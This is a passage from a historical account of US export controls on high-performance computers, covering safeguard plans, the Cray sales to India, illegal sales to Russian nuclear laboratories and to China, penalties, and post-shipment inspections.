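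Suppose she is secretly working for a weapons laboratory. On her own, she would have to get a disguised program past the peer reviewers, the guards, the maker's representative and later the auditors. That would be risky but perhaps possible, because models of weather and of explosions both calculate how fluids move, and none of the conditions required a certifier who knew what weapons code looks like.

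If the university itself were cooperating with the laboratory, she would have a much easier time, because the peer reviewers, the guards and most of the committee members would be on her side. Only the maker's staff, the consultant and the visiting inspectors would be left to stop her. Even the strictest plan depended on these few outsiders to detect this kind of "diversion-in-place", which the National Academies subpanel had worried about five years earlier.

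### Government certification, commercial buyers and breaches

BXA wrote the statement that the buyer's government had to sign. In it, a foreign agency certified that the buyer would follow the safeguards and had declared that it would use the computer only for the stated purposes. The agency also promised to tell the United States about any evidence that might affect the safeguards, such as a change of ownership, but did not promise to look for it. BXA could ask for further assurances in particular cases.

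A certificate from the buyer's government gave Washington a second party to complain to when the buyer was a private company. It was less useful when the buyer was a state institute, because the government vouching for the institute might itself have wanted the military work done.

BXA usually required less of buyers who used their computers only for financial services, insurance, reservations, point-of-sale systems, marketing lists, or stock control for shops and wholesalers. The rule on Tier 4 nationals was also looser for these buyers, who only had to prevent such people from programming the computer. A North Korean could book a seat through an airline's reservation system, for example, but could not write software for it. This was sensible as long as the owner continued to use the computer only for that business, because someone who can only enter transactions cannot make a computer simulate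 a warhead.

A buyer that suspected a violation had to inform the exporter and its own government immediately, and the exporter had to inform BXA. No condition required the buyer to report directly to the United States. The exporter's report could damage its own business, because BXA could respond by suspending or ending the licence, or by refusing licences for spare parts. This was a serious threat to the owner of a specialised supercomputer that only its maker could repair. The list did not require the buyer to return the machine, and it gave the maker no way to switch it off.

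Raising the performance threshold also relaxed the rules for computers that were already abroad. Under a provision that BXA added in 1994, foreign buyers no longer had to observe their licence conditions once their model of computer became eligible for export without an individual licence. For example, a civilian institute in China that had signed a plan in 1995 for a 5,000-MTOPS computer could have dropped most of its obligations, including guards and audits, when the civilian threshold rose to 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996. It would still have had to follow the general rules for exports of that type, such as the ban on passing the computer to a military user, and it would have remained answerable for earlier violations.

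A signed plan is good evidence that the buyer knew the limits and agreed to let inspectors in. The buyer could not easily plead ignorance later, and US officials had grounds to demand the logs or withhold parts. But a signature didn't show whether the buyer hired competent guards, kept honest logs or ran only approved programs, so someone had to examine the computer and its records after delivery. Plans also worked differently for different buyers, as the sales to India, Russia and China show.

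### The standard plan of the 2000s

By 2004 most buyers were signing a much shorter "standard" plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), BXA's successor, by then required licences for Tier 3 only above 190,000 MTOPS. Its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which was online that October, puts the share of Tier 3 licences with a standard plan at about 90 percent. The text of the standard plan is in BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, but that version dates from after the 2006 change of formula, so the plans that buyers signed in 2004 may have differed in detail.

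| Subject | Strictest plan under the 1996 list | Standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Anything not on the licence | Anything BIS has not approved; the plan names nuclear, chemical, biological and missile work |
| Upgrades | No specific condition | BIS must approve any that raise the computer's rating |
| Maker's staff | On site or readily available, and present for sensitive tasks | No regular role on site |
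| Programs | Guards and maker certify each one before full use | Guards inspect them "as necessary" |
| Usage logs | Guards read them daily and keep them for a year | Guards read them as far as necessary and keep them for two years |
| Processor time | Monthly amount on the licence | No monthly amount |
| Independent audit | Every quarter | None |
| Inspection | On short notice, at least once a year | On short notice, with no set frequency |
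| Buyer's government | Certifies the plan | Certifies mainly for military buyers, universities and very fast machines |

The standard plan dropped the separate development and production modes, the statistical profiles, the maker's remote audits, the committees, the peer review group and the monthly reports. The buyer no longer had to leave all maintenance, spare parts and operating-system changes to the maker. Guards could still remove a program that broke the rules, but the plan did not mention stopping a job in progress or reading its output.

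Most of these deleted conditions had given someone other than the buyer a role in running or monitoring the computer. Under the standard plan, the buyer's own staff chose the users, inspected the programs and kept the logs. US officials would see the results only if they visited or asked for the records. The longer retention period helped a little, but if nobody visited for three years, the buyer could already have discarded the first year's logs.

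BIS did not say why it had cut so much, but it was probably because the machines had changed. The 1996 conditions suited a supercomputer whose maker kept engineers nearby anyway. By 2004, many of the computers that needed a licence were large collections of ordinary processors that local technicians could maintain. Agencies could still add conditions if they thought a buyer or a machine was especially risky.

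The standard plan was also quicker to arrange. BIS encouraged exporters to have the buyer sign it before the agencies had finished their review, and to obtain an addendum later if the agencies wanted more.

A plan that needed government certification took longer, and BIS did not let the exporter handle the signed document. The buyer took the plan to the responsible agency in its own country. That agency certified it and gave it to an official at the US embassy, who forwarded it to the licensing officer in Washington. This route presumably made it harder for a seller to forge or alter a certificate. The exporter could still help find the right agency and explain the procedure. Licensed sales to China also needed an end-user certificate from the Chinese trade ministry, which issued them only to companies that were legal entities under Chinese law.

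### Remote users and added processors

In 1996 BXA had treated remote use largely as a matter of terminals and telephone lines. The standard plan instead prohibited "remote computational access" without permission. It defined computational access as the ability to create, load or execute a program, so retrieving stored data or entering a bank transaction in an approved program did not count. If BIS allowed remote access, the buyer had to protect the system and keep an audit trail of every user.

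Applicants had to say whether the computer would have remote users, where those users were and how much access they would have. If remote users could run any program, BIS might ask for an addendum for each remote site, usually signed by someone responsible there. A large company whose branches could run only certain business software needed just one plan, signed by an official of the parent company or by the system administrator. BIS looked especially closely at universities, research institutions and military buyers whose remote users would have full access. BXA had once wanted a guard to check each user before each session, but BIS now relied on signatures from the remote sites.

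The standard plan also dealt with buyers who might build up a large computer in instalments. BIS judged an application by the final size of the system. In its example, a buyer already owned a computer of 69,000 MTOPS and wanted to add 140,000. Each part was below the threshold of 190,000, but the exporter had to enter 209,000 on the application and describe the existing machine, including its number of processors and their speed. BIS warned that the combined rating is not always a simple sum. After delivery, the buyer could not enlarge the computer beyond its declared rating without permission. An exporter could apply this rule only to equipment it knew about. If a buyer added processors from a local shop, enforcement depended on the buyer reporting them or an inspector noticing them.

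### The requirement in today's regulations

In April 2006, in the same rule that retired MTOPS, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the list of conditions a safeguard plan might contain from the regulations. It still required a plan, but moved that requirement to the instructions for licence applications and referred exporters to a sample on its website. In November 2008, the online sample's clause on commercial buyers still referred to the supplement that the bureau had deleted two years before.

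The requirement was still in force as of May 2026. Under paragraph (c)(2) of Supplement No. 2 to Part 748, the United States requires safeguards for high-performance computers "to ensure that they are used for peaceful purposes". Anyone applying to send one to a Tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, must include a safeguard plan signed by the end user. The same applies to transfers within those countries and to parts for upgrading computers already there. In 2006, the named countries also included Libya and Sudan. The supplement now also lists the certifications exporters must provide for case-by-case review of certain AI chip sales to China.

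## Sales and refusals: India, Russia and China

### Weather computers under guard

In the mid-1980s India asked for an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, and the two governments spent about a year arguing over who would monitor its use. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, they reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. They did not publish the terms, but observers believed that Washington had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India had said would infringe its sovereignty. India's forecasters wanted a supercomputer because it could calculate a ten-day forecast in five hours. Weaker computers took more than 150 hours, by which time over half of the ten days would have passed.

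India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. In October 1987 it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, priced at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Until then Cray had sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. India signed the contract, and a maintenance agreement with Cray, on 5 May 1988, according to a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988). The smaller model was itself a kind of safeguard, since a weather centre with one processor would have less computing time to spare for other work.

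The Cray went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi. According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, an article in the Indian magazine *Down To Earth*, the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research and kept it under "direct US security" until 1994. This account is hard to reconcile with the reported concessions of 1986. Washington may have won back some control in the final agreement, or the security may have consisted mostly of Cray's own engineers, who had reason to be on site under the maintenance agreement.

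At least one attempt to use the computer for military work failed. In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that aeronautical engineers had asked to run urgent calculations for a light combat aircraft and for surface-to-surface missiles, and that the centre had turned them away. Cray cited this as proof that safeguards worked, according to the Washington Post story *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). Cray was defending another sale at the time, but the Indian newspaper had no such interest and was complaining about American high-handedness. The incident is good evidence that the centre refused an open request, but much weaker evidence against secret cooperation, because a centre that wanted to help the missile engineers would not have told a newspaper.

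The best description of physical security comes from Hong Kong, where the Observatory bought a Cray for weather forecasting. Tech Monitor reported that the US government wanted to ensure that China did not use it for anything else. The Observatory had to keep the computer behind a glazed wall, film it around the clock and admit only a handful of officers with security clearance. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster there, was not one of them, so he could not use the computer. These measures would not have shown what a cleared officer's program was calculating.

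### The second Cray for India

In 1990 Cray built another X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. A research institute with many departments is harder to supervise than a weather centre, and the sale met strong opposition. That April, an article in The Washington Post (1990) accused a small group of Bush administration officials of trying to sell supercomputers to India, Israel and Brazil, and alleged that all three countries had secret nuclear weapon and missile programmes.

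US agencies argued for two years over how to keep the computer away from weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. (Johnston says the deal collapsed in 1993 after four years of review, but that is too long for an application he dates to 1990.) The $10 million machine stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where the company removed the outer panels and used it to test spare parts, since nobody else wanted to pay that much for technology that was by then 11 years old.

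India had meanwhile put $10 million, the price of the Cray, into building its own supercomputer. Within three years its engineers had produced the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach writes that the latest model cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. India could use the Param for anything, including nuclear research, and sell it to anyone.

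Trade promoters saw this as an obvious blunder. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" for both American business and nonproliferation, and Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, said the government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought the outcome vindicated the policy. He argued that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Other nonproliferation advocates told Johnston that the wait had held back India's covert nuclear work. They added that Cray had not lost a customer to a foreign rival, because India would not have needed to build a supercomputer if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere.

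The refusal did set India back somewhat, because the Param was not a full substitute for a Cray. The figure of 28 describes raw speed, and users had to adapt their programs before they could get much of it. Engineers moved the weather centre's forecasting program from the Cray to three Indian computers. Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the Param version, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, whose organisation made the Param, replied that the program had been meant for a Cray and that his machine had still met the benchmarks. Bhasin had since joined Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray, so both men had a commercial interest in the comparison. Stronger evidence comes from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, a nuclear laboratory that had built its own parallel computer but was planning to buy a Cray in 1996. The head of its computer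 division explained that the centre would have to modify its own machines for high-speed jobs.

It is less clear that the delay slowed India's nuclear weapons, since simulations depend on test data and India had exploded only one device, in 1974, by the time Cray applied for its licence. *Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reports that the Department of Energy thought India could make better use of computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range after its nuclear tests in May 1998. The delay more plausibly slowed missile and aircraft design, since engineers in those fields had already tried to get time on the weather Cray.

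Any benefit was short-lived. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* records that IBM installed a computer of about 1,400 MTOPS at the same institute in 1994, under a Commerce Department licence, and upgraded it to about 5,800 MTOPS by June 1997.

The commercial damage was also modest outside India. Martin and Raghuram count 30 Param sales between 1991 and 1996, only four of them abroad, although Auerbach had mentioned at least five foreign buyers in 1993. Competition was more serious within India. *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (Down To Earth, 1994) reports that the government ordered an Indian-built standby for the weather Cray at a fortieth of the price. The Indian computers came without guards, logs or approved lists of users, and some went to the country's nuclear and defence laboratories. The United States had encouraged India to build them by holding out for better safeguards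 on one machine.

### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

Russia's nuclear weapon designers worked mainly at two laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, and first tried to buy American computers openly. In the autumn of 1995, two manufacturers applied for licences to supply them. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 1997), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, cites press reports that the applicants were IBM and Convex, a Hewlett-Packard company, and that the declared use was monitoring groundwater and atmospheric pollution.

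In the summer of 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, asked the US energy secretary for a much faster Convex computer, which could reach 22,275 MTOPS when fully expanded. He said openly that it would help maintain Russia's nuclear warheads, which its scientists could no longer test under the new test ban treaty. The computers in the pending applications, he said, would do civilian work.

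Commerce returned the pending applications "without action", which blocked the sales without formally refusing them. It told the companies that it knew too little about how the laboratories would use the computers. In December the State Department told the Russians that the sales were contrary to US policy. A safeguard plan would have been difficult to carry out here because, as Johnson noted, it would have had to detect weapons work on a "civilian" computer inside a nuclear weapons laboratory.

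While the agencies were considering these applications, Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer of workstations and servers, sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70 without applying for permission. It delivered them in the autumn of 1996 for $650,000. Milhollin (1997), in *Testimony*, told the same House subcommittee that two had eight processors and two had four, and that each could reach 4,400 MTOPS if the laboratory added processors.

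GAO calculated that the four computers would rate about 9,000 MTOPS if the laboratory linked them. If that total were spread evenly over the 24 processors, each larger computer would rate roughly 3,000 MTOPS and each smaller one 1,500. The smaller ones may therefore have been below the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers when they left the factory. Even then, an exporter needed a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use the computers for work on nuclear explosives.

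The US government learned of the sale from the buyer. In January 1997 Mikhailov announced that his ministry had obtained the Silicon Graphics computers and one from IBM. (Johnston dates the announcement to February, but Silicon Graphics had already sent Commerce a memorandum about the sale on 15 January.) Mikhailov said the computers were ten times faster than anything Russia had had before and would help confirm the reliability of its nuclear arsenal.

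The Department of Energy estimated a smaller improvement. Milhollin objected that the department had compared the new computers with a hypothetical network of nearly all the laboratory's desktop machines, rather than with the computers its designers had been using. He also pointed out that the department had an interest in the case because it relied on Silicon Graphics for part of its own warhead simulation programme.

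Silicon Graphics had exported the computers under the licence exception for civilian buyers. Edward McCracken, its chief executive, said the Russians had told the company the computers were for environmental science. He admitted "serious judgmental errors" and said the company had been naive. The order had come from the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, and he claimed not to have known that this was another name for Chelyabinsk-70.

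The excuse is hard to accept. The Commerce Department's 1995 directory of Russian defence sites gave the laboratory's product line as nuclear weapons development and listed no civilian products. The institute described its weapons work on its own website. Silicon Graphics had a sales office in Moscow with Russian staff, and the *New York Times* had reported Hewlett-Packard's application to sell to the same laboratory. Milhollin thought Silicon Graphics had broken the law deliberately. The public evidence does not prove that, but it shows that an hour of checking would have identified the buyer.

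### IBM and Arzamas-16

The IBM case is in some ways more troubling, because IBM had asked for permission to sell to the Russian weapons laboratories and so plainly knew what they were. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* identifies the computer that Mikhailov announced as an RS/6000 SP, apparently for Arzamas-16. Johnson cites press reports that a European distributor sold it to the atomic energy ministry for $7 million. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* gives ratings of 4,400 and 10,000 MTOPS for the computers that reached the two laboratories. The larger figure is presumably for the IBM machine. It looks high beside GAO's estimate of about 14,000 for all the known purchases combined, though the rating formula's discounts for linked processors could explain some of the gap.

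Mikhailov had mentioned one IBM computer, but GAO reported in 1998 that 17 had gone illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory. In July of that year IBM East Europe/Asia, the subsidiary responsible, pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law. BXA officials said the subsidiary had cooperated fully, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). Evidently, knowledge in one part of IBM had not been enough to stop another part from making a sale.

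### Buyers in China and Hong Kong

Silicon Graphics had made a larger sale in the spring of 1996, to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer, a Power Challenge XL with 16 processors, ran at about 6,000 MTOPS, and a World Bank loan paid for it. The company did not apply for a licence. Whether it needed one depended on whether the Academy counted as a civilian buyer.

There were good arguments for either answer. The Academy was China's main scientific research body, and it offered time on the computer to all the country's major scientific and technical institutes. Citing Chinese government publications, Milhollin listed the Academy's contributions to a flight computer and a warhead shield for intercontinental missiles, to torpedo guidance and to uranium enrichment. Some of that work dated from the 1970s. Joseph Dinucci, head of marketing at Silicon Graphics, told Milhollin that the company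 was "very comfortable" with the sale.

The US government investigated the sale but seems never to have established that it was illegal. When Silicon Graphics settled with the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2003, the charges about China were for failing to report exports, not for exporting without a licence. By then, investigators with access to intelligence had still not publicly settled whether the sale was legal, so an exporter would have struggled to tell in 1996.

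In 1997 Sun Microsystems shipped an E5000 server with 14 processors to Automated Systems, a company in Hong Kong. The South China Morning Post reported that Automated Systems sold it on to a supposed scientific institute in Beijing. US investigators found it at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which did military research, according to China Economic Review's *Sun settles over server sale*. (Diamond places it in a weapons laboratory run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, perhaps confusing it with the Academy's own purchase.) The computer ended up with neither Sun's direct customer nor the declared end user.

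Hong Kong was convenient for such a reseller because it was in Tier 2, where exporters needed a licence only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Legitimate sellers also used the higher limit. In December 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped a computer of 8,840 MTOPS to the Chinese University of Hong Kong without a licence, and almost immediately applied to upgrade it to 11,770. Milhollin concluded that the company had intended the higher speed from the start. He also noted that Hong Kong would become part of China the following July.

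In June 1997, press sources cited by Johnston reported that China had hundreds of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS, because buyers had ordered machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and then added processor boards. The upgrade was technically easy, and the original sale would not have needed a licence. However, when GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American computers in breach of the rules, the agencies provided none, though they may not have looked inside the machines.

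China replied that it had bought its computers through normal trade for weather forecasting, earthquake protection and research. The same month it unveiled the Yinhe-3, built by a military university and capable of 13 billion calculations per second, according to AP's *China Unveils Supercomputer*. GAO believed the capabilities of Chinese-made supercomputers were limited, and the Academy's willingness to buy from California suggests the same.

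### Exporters as judges of their own customers

Milhollin blamed the Russian and Chinese sales on the 1996 rules, which let exporters decide for themselves whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian. Commerce called this an honour system, but Milhollin called it a "dishonor" system because a company that asked fewer questions could make more sales. He also accused the department of making honest mistakes more likely. Early in 1996 the administration's nuclear experts had asked Commerce to send computer manufacturers a list of sensitive sites in Russia and China, but it had declined because it said US policy was against naming such sites in friendly countries. Milhollin wanted exporters to apply for a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3.

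William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BXA, answered this criticism at a hearing in June 1997, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997). He said that only six or seven companies made these computers and that, soon after the rules changed, his staff had met them to explain what to look for. Any company could ask about a particular buyer, and most of those interested in the Russian laboratories had asked and then applied for licences. In his view, the companies had little trouble identifying the military buyers, though one had not understood the guidance.

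The IBM case weakens this defence. IBM was one of the companies that had applied, as Reinsch thought they should, but its subsidiary later admitted 17 violations.

Reinsch was more persuasive about the difficulty of publishing a list. He said he had been trying to release names, but that doing so could reveal how American intelligence had learned what a site was for. At the time of the hearing, Commerce had named only two organisations, Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India. It added 13 more on 30 June. But secrecy cannot explain why Commerce omitted Chelyabinsk-70, whose purpose it had published in a directory two years earlier.

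A list would have helped less in China. Johnson, testifying again in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), said that civilian and military buyers there could be very difficult to tell apart. China bought 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to September 1997, more than any other Tier 3 country, and the exporters treated every sale as civilian.

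These cases are not evidence against safeguard plans themselves. The sellers of the Silicon Graphics and IBM computers in Russia had no licence, so there was no safeguard plan that could have failed. The Changsha computer may be an exception. The South China Morning Post reported that its installation there violated an American export licence, whereas China Economic Review describes a breach of the rule that required government approval. Even if there was a licence, the computer did not stay with its intended buyer, and a plan for a computer room in Beijing would have been useless in Changsha.

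No safeguard plan is known to have failed, but this is only mildly encouraging. Few computers had strict plans, the government kept licensing details confidential, and the most dangerous violations, in which the buyer's own guards cooperate, are also the least likely to be discovered.

The known cases also don't show how common illegal sales were. According to Diamond, Reinsch told Congress that American companies had exported 1,100 high-performance computers between January 1996 and March 1997, including 46 to China and eight to Russia. Dividing the handful of known violations by 1,100 would give a low rate, but only of violations that were discovered. The total came from the exporters' records, and Reinsch conceded that a company might forget a sale or lie about one.

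The Russian figure shows how uncertain the count was. Reinsch had counted eight computers in the whole country, but the two criminal cases eventually covered 21, four from Silicon Graphics and 17 from IBM. The numbers don't necessarily conflict, because some of the 21 may have been too slow to be included in the count or may have arrived outside the 15 months it covered. But an official who relied on the count alone in early 1997 would have badly underestimated how many American computers Russian weapons designers had.

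The known cases also probably misrepresent the typical offender. Chelyabinsk-70 bought under its official name, and then its minister boasted to the press. A more careful buyer would have used a civilian front and kept quiet, as whoever arranged the Changsha purchase did, and might never have appeared in the record. Reinsch told the senators that if he were the Chinese, he would set up a front company in the United States, run the calculations there and send home the results, which would leave no export to discover.

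### Penalties

| Company | Exports | Outcome | Criminal fine | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM East Europe/Asia | 17 computers to Arzamas-16 | Guilty plea, 1998; two-year export ban, suspended | $8.5 million | $171,000 |
| Silicon Graphics | Four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, with upgrades | Guilty plea to two felonies, 2003; three-year ban on exports to Russia, suspended | $1 million | $182,000 |
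| Sun Microsystems and two subsidiaries | The Changsha computer and a sale to Egypt | Settlement with Commerce | None in the settlement | $291,000 |

The civil penalties were small because the law capped them, at $11,000 per violation according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's charges against Sun. One of those charges was for leaving the licence number off the export declaration for a licensed 2,062-MTOPS computer for China. IBM and Silicon Graphics both paid the civil maximum. Silicon Graphics' $182,000 payment also settled charges over illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

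The criminal fines mattered more. Silicon Graphics paid nearly twice what it had received for the four computers, though this was a modest sum for a company of its size. The suspended bans would take effect only if the companies committed further violations. Both companies also temporarily lost use of the licence exception, Silicon Graphics for three years in Russia and IBM's subsidiary for two years everywhere, so officials would judge the buyers during those periods instead of leaving that to the seller.

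Silicon Graphics also had to get written consent before it repaired or maintained computers for any military or nuclear user in Russia. The government had used buyers' dependence on the manufacturer as a control before, but it imposed this requirement more than six years after delivery. By then a single Itanium processor had a higher rating than any of the four computers could have reached when fully expanded.

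## What inspections after delivery found

After the sales to Russia's weapons laboratories became public, Congress stopped letting exporters judge their own Tier 3 customers. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 required the government to review sales to these customers before shipment and to visit the computers afterwards. The visits were the main official check on whether buyers kept their promises.

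### The law of November 1997

President Clinton signed the act on 18 November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Exporters now had to notify Commerce before they sent a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in Tier 3. Commerce shared each notice with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the departments of Energy, Defense and State, and the five agencies had ten days to look into the buyer. If any of them objected in writing, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Otherwise, it could ship without one. Exports of faster computers and exports to known military buyers already required a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) put the procedure into effect on 3 February 1998.

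The act also required US officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a Tier 3 country after the day Clinton signed the act, whether or not the computer had needed a licence. Congress set no deadline for these visits, which were called post-shipment verifications.

Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned that the notices could create a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* replied that, by Commerce's own account, companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. But exporters sent in 938 notices between February 1998 and 19 March 1999, or about 16 a week.

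### What the ten-day review stopped

GAO reported what happened to these notices in a September 1999 report by Johnson. The agencies let 828 of the 938 sales go ahead, Commerce returned nine notices as incomplete, and the other 101 became licence applications because at least one agency objected. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, all on condition that the buyer follow a safeguard plan. It denied six and returned 79 without action.

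The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections and the Defense Department raised 55, often to the same sales. In 29 cases the arms control agency objected to Chinese telecommunications buyers, which its officials said had close ties to the military. An American sales office could easily have missed such ties.

Nine of the buyers had already received a high-performance computer under the earlier rules. Commerce pointed out that these nine accounted for only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO replied that they showed the new review could identify suspect buyers. But four of the nine were in India, and the agencies objected to them because of sanctions that followed India's May 1998 nuclear tests. The other five, four in China and one in Israel, are better evidence that exporters had missed something.

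### How a visit worked

Commerce sent either its own agents from the United States or commercial officers from the local embassy. The agents usually travelled in pairs for two or three weeks, during which they also checked prospective buyers and explained US rules to local companies. In fiscal 1998 they went to Russia twice and to Israel, Egypt and India once each.

At the site, the officials noted the computer's serial number and tried to tell whether anyone had upgraded it. If the buyer had passed it on, they recorded the new location and a contact there. They had to determine whether its use matched the stated purpose, whether anyone could log in from elsewhere, and why. They also looked for signs of military ownership or weapons work, including security that seemed too strict for a commercial business. (This last clue was of little help with buyers under a safeguard plan, who had guards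 because Washington had insisted on them.)

Commerce called a visit favourable if the officials had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the licence or licence exception. An unfavourable result could lead to an investigation.

### The first year's count

In the year after Clinton signed the act, companies exported 390 computers that required a visit. Commerce completed 104 of these visits, about 27 percent, and reported that all were favourable.

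| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Twelve others | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, officials visited about half the computers, and most of the remaining visits were planned or waiting for an embassy to act. This was much better coverage than before. In 1998 Johnson counted 20 embassy checks of computers in the previous three calendar years, plus 19 visits by special teams in 1997.

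The score was perfect partly because Commerce left a suspected diversion out of the results. On another visit, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of US rules. Commerce opened an investigation and listed the check as incomplete. Counting it would have made the record 104 favourable results and two suspected violations.

Inspectors depended on exporters' reports to know where to go, and GAO had found in 1998 that some of those reports named a reseller as the end user. One company gave "resale" as the end use for several sales. An inspector who followed such a report would arrive at a warehouse or sales office and have to trace the computer from there.

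Visits increased in the second year, but so did exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) reports more than 240 visits and nearly 700 exports, 473 of them to China. It gives the first year's total as 101 visits, while GAO gives 104. Over the two years, officials made roughly one visit for every three computers exported, so the number of unvisited computers was still growing.

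### Why a visit showed where a computer was but not what it did

Inspectors who visited a site could readily tell if a computer had been moved. If a university in Moscow had sold its server to a missile institute, they would have found the server missing or a machine with a different serial number in its place. The possibility of a visit also gave buyers a reason to keep the computer where it was.

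An inspection was much less useful against a buyer who kept the computer and ran forbidden programs on it. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a buyer could easily conceal how a computer was being used. They doubted that visiting officials could detect misuse, partly because the officials had no computer-specific training. Weapons software leaves no trace on the outside of the machine, and the operator can delete it before the officials arrive. Inspectors could learn more by examining the computer's data, but GAO judged that this would be costly and intrusive and would require expert analysis.

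Safeguard plans had promised inspectors much of what they needed, including usage logs and short-notice access, but the government hardly used these rights. In 1998 Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and they considered monitoring compliance with the plans to be ultimately the exporter's job. This left the manufacturer's staff as the main check, although the plans had treated them as one of several.

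The government had not checked much in earlier years either. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), State Department officials said they had verified compliance with a supercomputer security plan in only one case, in India, after allegations of tampering. They found no conclusive evidence of tampering but revised the security measures anyway. Between 1988 and 1992, the United States attached such plans to more than a dozen supercomputer sales, 12 of them to Brazil. The absence of known breaches in those years is therefore very weak evidence of how the buyers behaved.

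### Untrained inspectors and local staff

The same 1994 audit covered embassy checks on nuclear-related goods in general. Computers accounted for more than 60 percent of the checks in the eight countries that most worried GAO. Embassy staff said they had no training in how a buyer might divert such goods. Commerce often requested checks without explaining why or listing the licence conditions, so an official could visit a buyer without knowing which promises to ask about.

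Some embassies sent local employees to inspect facilities in their own countries, which exposed those employees to pressure from their governments. In Hong Kong, one local employee had done all the inspections without direct supervision for 17 years. In Israel, a former employee of the Israeli foreign service did most of them without an American present until early 1992.

GAO also found checks that had missed weapons work. In 1988 the embassy in Pakistan called a computer buyer reliable without visiting it, although the buyer was on the premises of a military facility that the Energy Department linked to sensitive nuclear activities. A year later, US officials in Iraq toured a plant called Bader General Establishment and approved it as a recipient for a machine tool. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that the plant had been a primary contributor to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.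 Commerce never approved the application to export the machine tool, but the Iraqi case is more worrying than the Pakistani one because the officials had visited the site. Both checks took place before licensing, but the same staff followed much the same procedure after delivery.

Similar problems persisted after the 1997 law. In January 2004 GAO reported on 428 checks of dual-use goods of all kinds in countries of concern during fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Officials had rated 62 of the checks favourable without seeing the item. GAO also interviewed 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia. Only five had a copy of their licence conditions, and nine said US officials had not asked about compliance. Some Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sales contract.

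Most of the agents who answered GAO's survey considered computers among the easier goods to check. About two-thirds found it generally or very easy to assess whether users of digital computers were following their licence conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the Energy Department scientists' view, unless the agents were thinking mainly of conditions such as location and ownership.

Expert inspectors could do better, at least with some goods. In February 2003, Commerce and Defense engineers spent a day studying a set of semiconductor manufacturing tools, then examined them in China and determined that the company had followed its licence conditions. Such tools may be easier to judge than a general-purpose computer because what they can produce depends on physical features that an engineer can inspect.

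### China's conditions

China received nearly half of the computers exported in the first year and allowed almost no visits. It had refused American inspections since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty. In June 1998, around the time of Clinton's visit to Beijing, its trade ministry agreed to an arrangement for checks, but the agreement was not legally binding. The administration said China would object to publication of the terms. Johnson listed them in Senate testimony in May 2000:

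- China did not consider itself bound to grant an American request for a check.
- A Chinese ministry, not US officials, would carry out the check.
- US embassy and consular commercial staff could attend only if China invited them.
- China would decide when a check took place, and whether it took place at all.
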